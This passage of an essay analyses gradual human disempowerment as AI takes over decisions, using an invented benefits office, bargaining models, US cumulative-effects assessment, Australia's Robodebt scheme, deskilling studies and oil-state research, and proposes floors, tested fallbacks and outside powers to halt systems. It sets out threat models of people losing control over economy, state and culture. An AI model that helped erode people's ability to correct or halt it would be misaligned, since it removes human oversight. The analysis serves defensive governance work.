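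Fearon suggests that political parties, ethnic groups and firms may face the same problem, but the model only partly fits the drift toward disempowerment. State 2 faces an opponent who wants its territory, and it gets only peace in return for its concessions. The drift may involve no opponent, and people usually gain from each step.

### Seventeen good years

An invented example combines Kahn's problem with Fearon's. People start with full control of an economy and receive all its income. Each year they can accept a change that cuts their share by 4% of what they still have and raises total output by 6%. Their income is their share multiplied by output, so each change raises it by about 1.8% (0.96 × 1.06 = 1.0176). A change needs the consent of whoever holds more than half of the control, and people agree because their income will rise.

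| Year | People's share of control | Total output | People's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 82% | 134 | 109 |
| 10 | 66% | 179 | 119 |
| 16 | 52% | 254 | 132 |
| 17 | Just under 50% | 269 | 135 |
| 24, after harsher changes | 24% | 405 | 97 |

In year 17 their share falls below half. Their income is up about 35%, but they can no longer block the next change. Suppose every later change cuts their share by 10% and still raises output by 6%. Their income then falls by 4.6% a year, and by year 24 they are poorer than when they started, although the economy is four times as large.

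The sharp line at half is artificial, and so is the assumption that control and income shrink together. In a democracy, someone who earns nothing has the same vote as anyone else. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments find it hard to cut pensions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and it is unclear how well pensioners would do if hardly anyone worked. The argument depends on how much people's economic role affects their ability to refuse a change, which Fearon's model treats as the sensitivity of the odds. Kulveit and colleagues think the effect is large, but nobody has measured it.

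### Foresight, floors and promises

Foresight would be enough for the people in the example, who would turn down the change in year 17 if they could see what it meant. They would give up a 1.8% raise and keep 52% of the control. State 2 foresees everything that will happen but still loses, because refusing would mean war. Foresight therefore helps where refusing does little harm. A benefits office that turns down an upgrade loses some speed, but a country that keeps people in its defence planning while its rivals automate could lose far more.

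People would also have to know where the line is. If they knew only that it lay between 40% and 70%, they would have to stop after year 8 to be safe, with their income up only 15%.

A floor would require less of them. Suppose a law forbids any change that would take people's share of control below 60%. The last permitted change comes in year 12, when they have 61% of the control and 23% more income. By year 17 they are about 8% poorer than they would have been without the law, unless somebody has found a way to raise output without reducing their share. The floor gives everyone a reason to look for one. People have to adopt the floor while they still can, and make it harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Otherwise, they will be offered more income the next year in exchange for lowering it slightly.

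A veto may not help much without a floor. Fearon conjectures that a division neither state would fight over would last if both had to agree to any change. But the people in the example have a veto for 16 years and never use it, because they gain from every change.

Those who gain control could instead promise never to abuse it, but after year 17 nothing makes them keep that promise. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and bargaining over future power to the same difficulty with commitment. A promise is more credible if whoever makes it gives something up now. For example, the benefits office's supplier could deposit its software with the public auditor, so the office could switch suppliers if the terms got worse. That works for one contract, but across a whole economy thousands of firms and offices would have to make the promise, and most of them don't think they are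 taking control from anyone.

### How losses in one area weaken the others

The example treats control as a single quantity, but Kulveit and colleagues divide it among the economy, the state and culture. They consider the natural objection that the three keep one another in check. For instance, governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments.

Their main reply is that influence can also run the other way through the same channels. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and the owners of most of the largest social media sites already invest heavily in developing it. The same incentives also act on all three areas at once. Firms want cheaper work, states want an advantage over rivals, and some people with close relationships with AI want others to stop disapproving. Any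 one area is therefore unlikely to stay healthy long enough to rescue the other two.

The checks also worked on tobacco eventually, as governments restricted advertising and smoking fell a great deal in many countries. But that took decades and depended on harm that could be counted, and the officials, doctors and juries who acted on it were all people. Kulveit and colleagues describe six channels between the three areas but don't estimate how strong any of them is, so their argument makes a spiral plausible but gives little indication of how fast it would develop.

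A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere, a pattern called shifting the burden. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would restore household finances but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Their economic security would then rest entirely on politics, where AI may also be weakening their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues find the same pattern in culture. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state guards against that, but leaves the state more exposed if AI is shaping what voters believe. Redistribution and regulation can still be the right choice, but whoever proposes a remedy in one area should estimate how it would affect people's influence in the other two.

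### AI as a complex system

Complexity theory studies systems whose parts interact so much that nobody can predict the whole by examining each part. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply it to AI. Many applications run on a few underlying models, so a small defect in one model can cause related failures in many places. AI output also influences what people write and do, which becomes training data for new models. They criticise the EU AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, since such chains of effects are hard to foresee.

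They recommend acting early, on limited information, as governments do when they close borders at the start of a pandemic. They also want measures that work at scale, and suggest that human oversight may be too slow, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. Automated oversight is an awkward response to the drift because it shifts the burden again. An office that uses one AI system to check another may catch more errors, but its staff may understand less.

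*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that rules often displace harm instead of removing it, because firms and offices reorganise around the categories that regulators choose. For example, if the legislature required a person to sign every refused claim, the office could comply and still let software write the medical summary that person relies on. Paz wants regulators to map who influences each decision and simulate how everyone might respond to a rule before adopting it. Paz also argues that sorting AI systems by risk cannot work, however refined the categories, but the general properties of complex systems are not enough to support that claim. Risk categories can still be useful if someone also checks where the harm has moved.

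### Cumulative-effects assessment

Environmental officials have tried to add up small harms for about fifty years. A single marina or drainage permit may do little damage to an estuary, but hundreds of them would ruin it. In 1982 the biologist William Odum applied Kahn's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" to this problem.

The US National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Rules issued by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality in 1978 also required agencies to consider a project's effects combined with those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) says that such combined effects can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

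The Council on Environmental Quality's handbook *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) turned this into eleven steps. An agency first chooses the effects that matter, the area, the period and the other actions to include. It then describes the resource at risk, the pressures on it and a baseline. Finally, it works out causes, judges how serious the total effect is, changes its plans if necessary and monitors the results. The handbook's most useful idea is to begin with the resource instead of the project. An official who asks how much more harm a river's fish can withstand will find a more serious problem than one who asks what a new dam does to the river.

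Agencies mostly assessed cumulative effects badly. Researchers examined 89 of the shorter assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies wrote about 45,000 short assessments a year, against 450 full ones, and according to the Council the short ones tended to underestimate cumulative effects. NEPA also regulates only procedure, so an agency that found alarming cumulative effects could still go ahead.

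Other countries have had similar trouble. *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment* reports that practice in New Zealand has fallen short of what its system could achieve, given weak guidance and confusing case law. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* found that, despite legal requirements, most of the management plans it examined mentioned cumulative effects once or not at all. Other procedures may cover some of the gap.

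Assessing a whole region before anyone proposes a project looks more promising. *Regional Assessments Under the Canadian Impact Assessment Act* cites a review of 42 Canadian regional assessments, 88% of which paid significant attention to cumulative effects. The Australian and Queensland governments spent two years on a strategic assessment of the Great Barrier Reef. According to *Cumulative effects assessment under the World Heritage and Ramsar regimes*, it led to the reef's first policy on cumulative impacts. These cases show that officials can add up cumulative effects when that is their main task, but they don't show that doing so changed what people did to the reef.

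### The American rollback

The US requirement proved easy to remove. A 2020 rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), repealed the definition of cumulative impact and required agencies to leave out effects they had no legal power to prevent. The Biden administration restored the definition in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the Council on Environmental Quality's rules, and the Council withdrew all of them the next month. The Council confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

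Agencies may still add up the effects of separate actions. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Scarlett (2025) told them that the statute "does not employ the term" cumulative effects but does require them to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, cumulative or not. She also told them to put efficiency and certainty ahead of any other policy aim that could cause delay. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025), the Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior replaced large parts of their own regulations with procedures that they regard as non-binding.

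Supporters of the rollback reasonably complained that reviews had become long and slow. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, because fear of litigation was making the reviews even longer. An AI equivalent that required a long report for every software purchase would also deserve to be rolled back, and it probably would be.

The 2020 exclusion is the part of this history most relevant to AI. If every agency ignores what it cannot prevent, and each can prevent only its own small part, no agency assesses the total, even though each agency's choice sounds sensible on its own.

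### What an assessment for AI would list

For disability benefits, the main elements of the 1997 method might translate like this:

| Element | Equivalent for disability benefits |
|---|---|
| The resource at risk | People's ability to notice a wrong decision and change it |
| Boundaries that follow the resource | Every body that handles a claim, from medical assessors to appeals |
| Past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them | Systems in use, signed contracts, planned upgrades, and the AI tools of doctors and claimants' lawyers |
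| A baseline | The share of claims that people decided before the first system |
| A threshold | The fewest experienced caseworkers who could keep decisions going without the system |
| Effects that add up or interact | Claims that no person examines at any stage; several bodies that rely on one supplier |
| Alternatives and monitoring | A version that keeps more human decisions, and a later check of what officials predicted |

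The interactions are the hardest part, because officials cannot calculate them from separate reports. Suppose every claim passes through a medical assessment, a decision and a fraud check, at three different bodies. Each body reports that software alone handles 80% of its cases and that a person examines the other 20%. If people at different bodies never examine the same claim, 40% of claims go through without any human attention. If they all examine the same difficult claims, the figure is 80%. The reports are the same in both cases, so somebody has to follow individual claims through all three bodies to find the real figure.

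### Who owns the total

The Council's handbook cites a finding that more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. All of these agencies could serve as Lindblom's watchdogs and do their jobs well without any of them protecting the delta as a whole. AI regulation has the same gap. A medical regulator can examine the assessment software and a data protection authority can examine the automated decision, but neither is responsible for how much say people still have over the benefit system.

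Since 2023, NEPA itself has required a lead agency and a single coordinated document when a proposal needs action by several federal agencies. This settles who adds up the effects of one proposal, but it does not help with forty separate proposals over ten years, which is how the drift would probably happen.

A permanent body responsible for adding up the steps would fit better, but each obvious candidate has a drawback. The finance ministry can stop a purchase, but it also receives the savings. The public auditor is independent, but usually can't stop anything. A new agency in control of all government use of AI would be a powerful office that AI sellers would have strong reason to win over.

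It seems safer to split the work, with the auditor keeping and publishing the running total and the legislature setting a floor. A body whose proposal would take the total below the floor would then have to either restore human decisions somewhere else or ask the legislature to vote on the whole change, including the earlier steps, which is Kahn's X.

Officials would try to avoid that vote, most simply by splitting a large purchase into several small ones. The auditor should therefore count the decisions that move from people to software, whatever the size of the contract. Translation tools and spelling checkers would add almost nothing to the count, but a cheap update that lets the benefits system decide claims by itself would add all of those claims.

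## Undoing a step that went wrong

A legislature that votes on the whole change may decide that some of the earlier steps were mistakes. Lindblom's case for small steps assumes that officials can then reverse them. Australia and the Netherlands both had to reverse partly automated benefit decisions that had gone wrong, and both took years.

### How Robodebt removed the human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover money the government thought it had overpaid to people on benefits. For years the Department of Human Services had compared what people declared with what their employers told the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department took most of this work away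 from its officers, according to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

Under Robodebt, people received a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so they appear to have earned money while on benefits, and the system bills them for money they don't owe.

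The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people back to the website. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Robodebt started with a pilot in April 2015, followed by a limited online release in July 2016. From September the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. Nobody properly evaluated the early stages, so the rollout resembled Lindblom's method only in its small steps. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would settle most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced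 debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came before the scheme existed, in February 2015, when ministers were briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said it wouldn't, and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission thought a bill to allow averaging would have met opposition in parliament, so the omission also avoided a public argument.

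| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The social services department's lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law | The Cabinet proposal said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | Journalists and the national welfare council described false debts | Ministers attacked the critics and said the system had not changed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal | Officials gave a false explanation, and the Ombudsman's report in April called the debts accurate |
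| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging in the others |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government settled a court case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

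Lindblom's watchdogs were all in place, and several noticed the problem. But the Ombudsman relied on the departments for information. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one intentionally misled the social services department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was legal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

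Newspapers reported the harm, including a young man's suicide, within about four months of the full launch. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to stop the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and once that advice arrived, the government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration that averages alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, a minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging, about five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry. The Royal Commission began work only in 2022, so it had no part in stopping the scheme, though it established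 who had known what.

The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action, which paid people about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), 13 years after the pilot.

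### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, software played a smaller part. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Most of the harsh treatment came from the rules and the people who applied them. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

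The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the Council of State, the country's highest court for most such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents later qualified for compensation. Relying on any one watchdog would be unwise, since court cases ended the Australian scheme but the Dutch court had upheld the rule that did the damage.

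Neither scheme used anything like the AI of 2026. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and a modern system might well have detected that someone's earnings were uneven. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about how often AI would make such mistakes, but better evidence about how governments behave once they have automated a decision and counted the savings. Governments would probably behave similarly with modern AI.

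The benefits office may never injure people as visibly as the false debts did in Australia, which gave people a reason to go to court. Australian law also set a standard, actual fortnightly income, that lawyers could measure averaging against. If no law sets how many claims a person must decide, a court has no similar standard to enforce. But a manager with no illegality to hide might reverse course faster than the Australian ministers did.

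### Fading skills

The Collingridge dilemma implies that going back becomes harder as people adapt to a technology. One reason could be that they lose the skill to work without it. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors then worked with or without it depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5),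 or about a fifth in relative terms.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find, and had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. The result is more striking because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

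A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of such deskilling. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of it. The trial followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, although three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in that last phase.

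The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced doctors excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate. But the two studies' intervals overlap, and the studies counted different things, so it remains unproven that experts lose their skill after a few months of working with AI. The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, so neither study tested what would happen at the benefits office, where caseworkers stop deciding claims altogether.

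Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because they compared doctors' assisted work with unassisted work that using AI may have made worse. Zhou doubts that anyone can support this claim without checking how each trial was designed. A benefits office can avoid the problem if it has a baseline from before its system arrived.

### Lost staff, poor records and people who profit

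An agency that returns to human casework can let rusty caseworkers practise, but it has to replace those who have left. Robodebt's online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to answer enquiries. After the Royal Commission, a speaker quoted in AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* described "literally thousands" of new permanent positions. Australia was rebuilding the service while many people still knew how to run it.

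Poor records made the Australian reversal cruder. Some people couldn't get old payslips because their employers had gone out of business, and the debt notices didn't show how the system had calculated the amounts. The government refunded or cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, whether or not the person had been overpaid. A benefits office that had kept only its system's decisions for four years could face a similar choice between reopening every claim and letting them all stand. It would be much better off if it had also kept the evidence behind each decision and the version of the software that made it.

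The supplier of the benefits system earns money from every claim and probably knows the most about what leaving would involve. Its warnings about the cost of switching may be honest, but the office will find them hard to check. In Australia, though, the government itself had the strongest interest in continuing, because it had already counted the savings. The human services department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme, then never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

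### Pierson on increasing returns

In an increasing-returns process, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first few draws strongly influence the final mix, while later ones hardly change it. Making the chances even again would take one added black ball after a single red draw, but 50 after 50 red draws in a row.

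Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four could apply to the benefits office. The office has paid a large set-up cost to connect the system to its databases. Its staff have learned to run the system and stopped learning to decide claims. The tax office and the appeals body have adapted their software to match. Expecting automation to last also helps to make it last, as in Collingridge's hedging circle.

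Firms also get stuck with bad methods, but they may then lose customers to firms with better ones. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that avoidable lock-in is rare for this sort of reason, since investors can profit by backing whichever option is better in the long run. Pierson accepts that this argument has some force for markets but thinks it has little for political institutions. The benefits office can get better software from a rival supplier, but nobody can open a second office to compete for its claimants.

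Politicians also tend to think short-term. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on the pension system's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". A minister who brought back human caseworkers would likewise have to pay for recruitment and accept slower decisions now, while most of the benefit would go to a successor. And political rules are often deliberately hard to change, because their makers want to bind their opponents.

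All this explains why reversal tends to get harder over time, but not how quickly. Robodebt stayed in place for four years, yet the government stopped income averaging with one announcement. Pierson also notes that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did with metric units, though switching was fairly easy in that case.

### What a way back is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own. They were writing about development that destroys a natural area. If people will know more later but can't undo the development, its expected benefits must exceed its expected costs by some margin to justify going ahead, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

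An invented example shows how large the margin can be. Suppose an office gains 10 from automating a task in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that the automation turns out to be harmful in the second. In that case the office loses 40 unless it can reverse the automation. It learns whether the automation is harmful at the start of the second period, even if it has waited to automate.

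| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (70%) | Second period if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate with no way back | 10 | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait, then automate only if harmless | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Automate with a free way back | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |

Automating now with no way back has an expected total of 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 5, which is better than never automating but worse than the 7 from waiting. With a working fallback, the office gets the early gain and avoids the later loss, for an expected total of 17. The fallback is therefore worth up to 10, the difference between 17 and 7. If keeping spare caseworkers costs 3 in each of the two periods, the office should keep them and automate now, for a total of 11.

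The value of a fallback depends heavily on the risk. If the chance of harm is only 10%, automating with no fallback is worth 15, waiting is worth 9, and automating with a free fallback is worth 19. The fallback is then worth at most 4, and for something like a spelling checker it would be worth almost nothing.

The office may also automate because it believes its caseworkers could take over again, and then find that they can't. It expected the choice to be worth 17, but it was really worth 5, so the office would have done better to wait.

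The office may learn less by waiting than it does in the table. If the harm appears only after adoption, and no other office has tried the system, waiting is worth nothing, because the office still won't know in the second period whether the system is harmful. The example also depends on officials undoing the step as soon as they learn of the harm. The Australian government had good evidence by January 2017 and carried on until November 2019, so even with a perfect fallback, much of the loss would have happened.

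### Checks before the next step

The benefits office can most easily arrange a way to return decisions on claims to its staff before it lets its system make them. At that point it still has several hundred people who can do the work, and the supplier still wants the contract.

The office first needs a tested manual fallback. Once a year, it could switch the system off in one region for two weeks, with little notice, and have people decide the claims. It would compare their speed and mistakes with the record from before the first system. The test should include the connections to other bodies, because caseworkers can't do much if medical assessors now send their reports in a form that only software can read. Claimants in that region may wait longer, so the office should exempt anyone who urgently needs the money.

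How long recovery would take depends on how many staff the office keeps for the fallback. Suppose it needs 400 caseworkers to run without the system, and each trained caseworker can train three others in six months. If it has kept 40, it will have 160 after six months and more than enough after a year. If it has kept seven, it will need 18 months, and if it has kept none, nobody can do the training. Claims would pile up meanwhile, because the trainers would have little time for them. The Polish study is reason enough to have the 40 caseworkers decide some claims without the system's advice, even though the Norwegian trial suggests that the danger may be smaller.

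The permission to automate should also have an expiry date. Normally the people who want to end an arrangement have to make the case for ending it, and Pierson's account suggests that they will usually fail. If permission lapses after, say, three years, the people who want to continue have to make the case instead. The Australian government twice extended Robodebt to further years of benefit payments, the second time in late 2016, as complaints were mounting. A required evaluation before each extension might have stopped it. But an expiry date won't help if the office can't run without the system, because the legislature will then have to renew the permission whatever the evaluation finds.

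Finally, the legislature should name someone outside the office who can order it to stop. In Australia the Ombudsman could only report, and the tribunal could only correct one debt at a time. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would help but would not include the power to halt them. Several of its other recommendations would give someone with that power information to act on. Departments would publish the rules their systems follow, the tribunal's successor would publish its important first-level decisions on benefits, and officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Officials would also have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they hadn't.

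The law could require the benefits office to suspend the system's method within a month if a tribunal finds it unlawful, unless a higher court allows it to continue. This rule would have halted averaging by mid-2018, more than a year before the Australian government gave it up. It would sometimes suspend a sound system because of one mistaken ruling, so the office would need caseworkers who could take over.

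## Keeping the power to correct in human hands

Robodebt ended because claimants sued, lawyers took their cases, and the Solicitor-General gave the government advice it didn't want. AI can increasingly do the work of such lawyers and officials. The drift may therefore weaken the people who correct policy, and that possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that small steps will deal with it as they eventually dealt with pesticides.

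### What mutual adjustment needs from people

To take part in partisan mutual adjustment, a group needs a voice, meaning it can work out what it wants and say so. It also needs leverage, meaning others lose something if they ignore it. AI could give a group a better voice while taking away its leverage.

Suppose the benefits office has 400 caseworkers and they go on strike. Decisions stop, and the minister has to negotiate. Once the system decides most claims and only 40 caseworkers remain, a strike barely slows the payments. The union may well write better submissions than before by using AI to analyse every proposal, but the minister can ignore them with few consequences.

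| What correction needs | Who supplies it at the benefits office | What may change if AI supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who notices a problem | Caseworkers and claimants | Software may catch more errors, but mostly the kinds that somebody told it to look for |
| Groups that know what they want | Union members and claimants who argue over a proposal | Submissions improve, but fewer members may have thought about them |
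| A price for ignoring a group | Caseworkers who can stop work | Payments continue during a strike |
| Someone who can refuse an order | Caseworkers who won't apply a cruel rule | Whoever builds or configures the system decides what it refuses |
| Officials who can judge a complaint | Managers, judges and legislators | They may need AI to tell them whether the complaint is right |

Votes give people leverage that doesn't depend on their work. It therefore matters a great deal whether elections would still bind a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour, taxes or military service.

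### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Kulveit and colleagues think elections would lose much of their force if AI did most of the work. Tax revenue would then come mainly from the profits AI generated, so the government would lose less by neglecting people who didn't receive them.

Police and soldiers restrain a government too. They come from the population, so a government that treats it badly enough risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken these restraints, and think a state might learn to predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it.

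An AI system could also refuse orders if its developer trained it to. But the refusal would depend on one company instead of thousands of soldiers, and a government can pressure a company. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, the US Department of Defense retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk.

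Kulveit and colleagues also warn that laws drafted by AI might become so complex that citizens could not understand them without AI. This would partly extend a familiar problem, since many people already need a lawyer for a tax dispute. The problem would be new if lawyers and judges also needed AI to understand the law.

### What research on oil states finds

Governments funded mainly by oil offer a partial test of the tax argument. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. From 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

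In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute the link between oil and authoritarian rule. They argue that earlier studies attributed to oil the effects of other lasting differences between countries. Using data going back to 1800, they found that changes in a country's oil wealth did not make it less democratic. Ross replies that their own data show the effect when the years after 1980 are analyzed separately.

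Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think any resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies around the end of the last century, and Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies consolidate. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame democratic backsliding in Guyana, where oil wealth is recent, on winner-take-all elections and ethnic polarisation rather than oil.

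Experiments on whether taxes make people hold governments to account also disagree:

- Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a property tax campaign that reached randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large Congolese city. It raised political participation, such as attending town hall meetings, by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Only 11.6% of owners in those neighbourhoods paid, so it may have mattered more that the state asked than that people handed over money.
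- An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, which Ross describes, found that people monitored officials more closely when the money came from taxes, but not when it came from a windfall.
- In Ghana and Uganda, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, asked people to sign petitions and donate money to scrutinise public spending. About half did so, and they were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or foreign aid.
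- *Accountability and taxation* reports that taxes raised the demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it before the government collected it.

The last result casts some doubt on an otherwise attractive remedy, in which a government pays AI profits out to citizens and taxes part of them back so that everyone is a taxpayer again. The doubt arises because people would be taxed on money they had held but not earned.

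The oil research is fairly reassuring for established democracies. Results are mixed on whether oil harms democracies at all, but there is much better evidence that it keeps existing dictatorships in power. If AI revenue works the same way, it may do less to take power from voters than to stop people from regaining power they have already lost. The 1970s also suggest that the effect depends on who receives the money. If AI companies keep most of their profits, the state won't become a rentier, though the companies may become very powerful.

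Oil money also replaces only taxes, not workers or soldiers. The Shah of Iran had enough of it to rule without an alliance with any independent social class, yet he fell in 1979. Oil workers had gone on strike and cut off most of his exports, and the army finally declared itself neutral. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would have faced neither problem, so if AI replaced workers and soldiers as well as taxpayers, the effects would probably be greater than those seen in oil states.

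### Lindblom's doubts about business

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom explained why he had come to think that business outweighed the other watchdogs. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books summarises his account of how business holds power in a democracy. Managers decide where to invest, which technology to adopt and how to organise work, and consumers control these decisions only loosely. Governments need the investment, so they encourage it with subsidies, tariffs and tax breaks. Companies also spend far more on politics than unions can.

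Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Much of this influence requires no lobbying, since a minister who fears that firms will stop investing may give way before anyone asks. An AI company could have two sources of this advantage if a government relied on it both for economic growth and for running its own offices.

Lindblom also described a "circularity" in democratic control. Voters are supposed to direct the government, but companies help shape what voters want. Mobil Oil gave his argument some support when it tried to sway public opinion by paying for a newspaper advertisement attacking his book. AI companies could have more direct influence than advertisers, because people ask their products for advice.

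In the 1979 article that argued small steps can change policy quickly, Lindblom limited his claims for mutual adjustment. He thought it worked on ordinary issues, where many groups compete, but poorly on "grand" ones such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations, because years of persuasion had narrowed what people thought worth debating. Whether people should run the welfare state is a grand issue in this sense, while whether one office should buy a better system is an ordinary one. The watchdogs may therefore argue vigorously over each purchase but hardly discuss whether people will still run the welfare state after many of them.

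The privileged position of business has limits. In 1970, Congress passed strong laws on air pollution and workplace safety that many businesses disliked. Lindblom thought that workers were becoming less deferential to business and more demanding. The reviewer adds that business poses no totalitarian threat because it uses its power piecemeal, but this is less reassuring when the drift toward disempowerment is also piecemeal.

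### AI in lawmaking and money in AI politics

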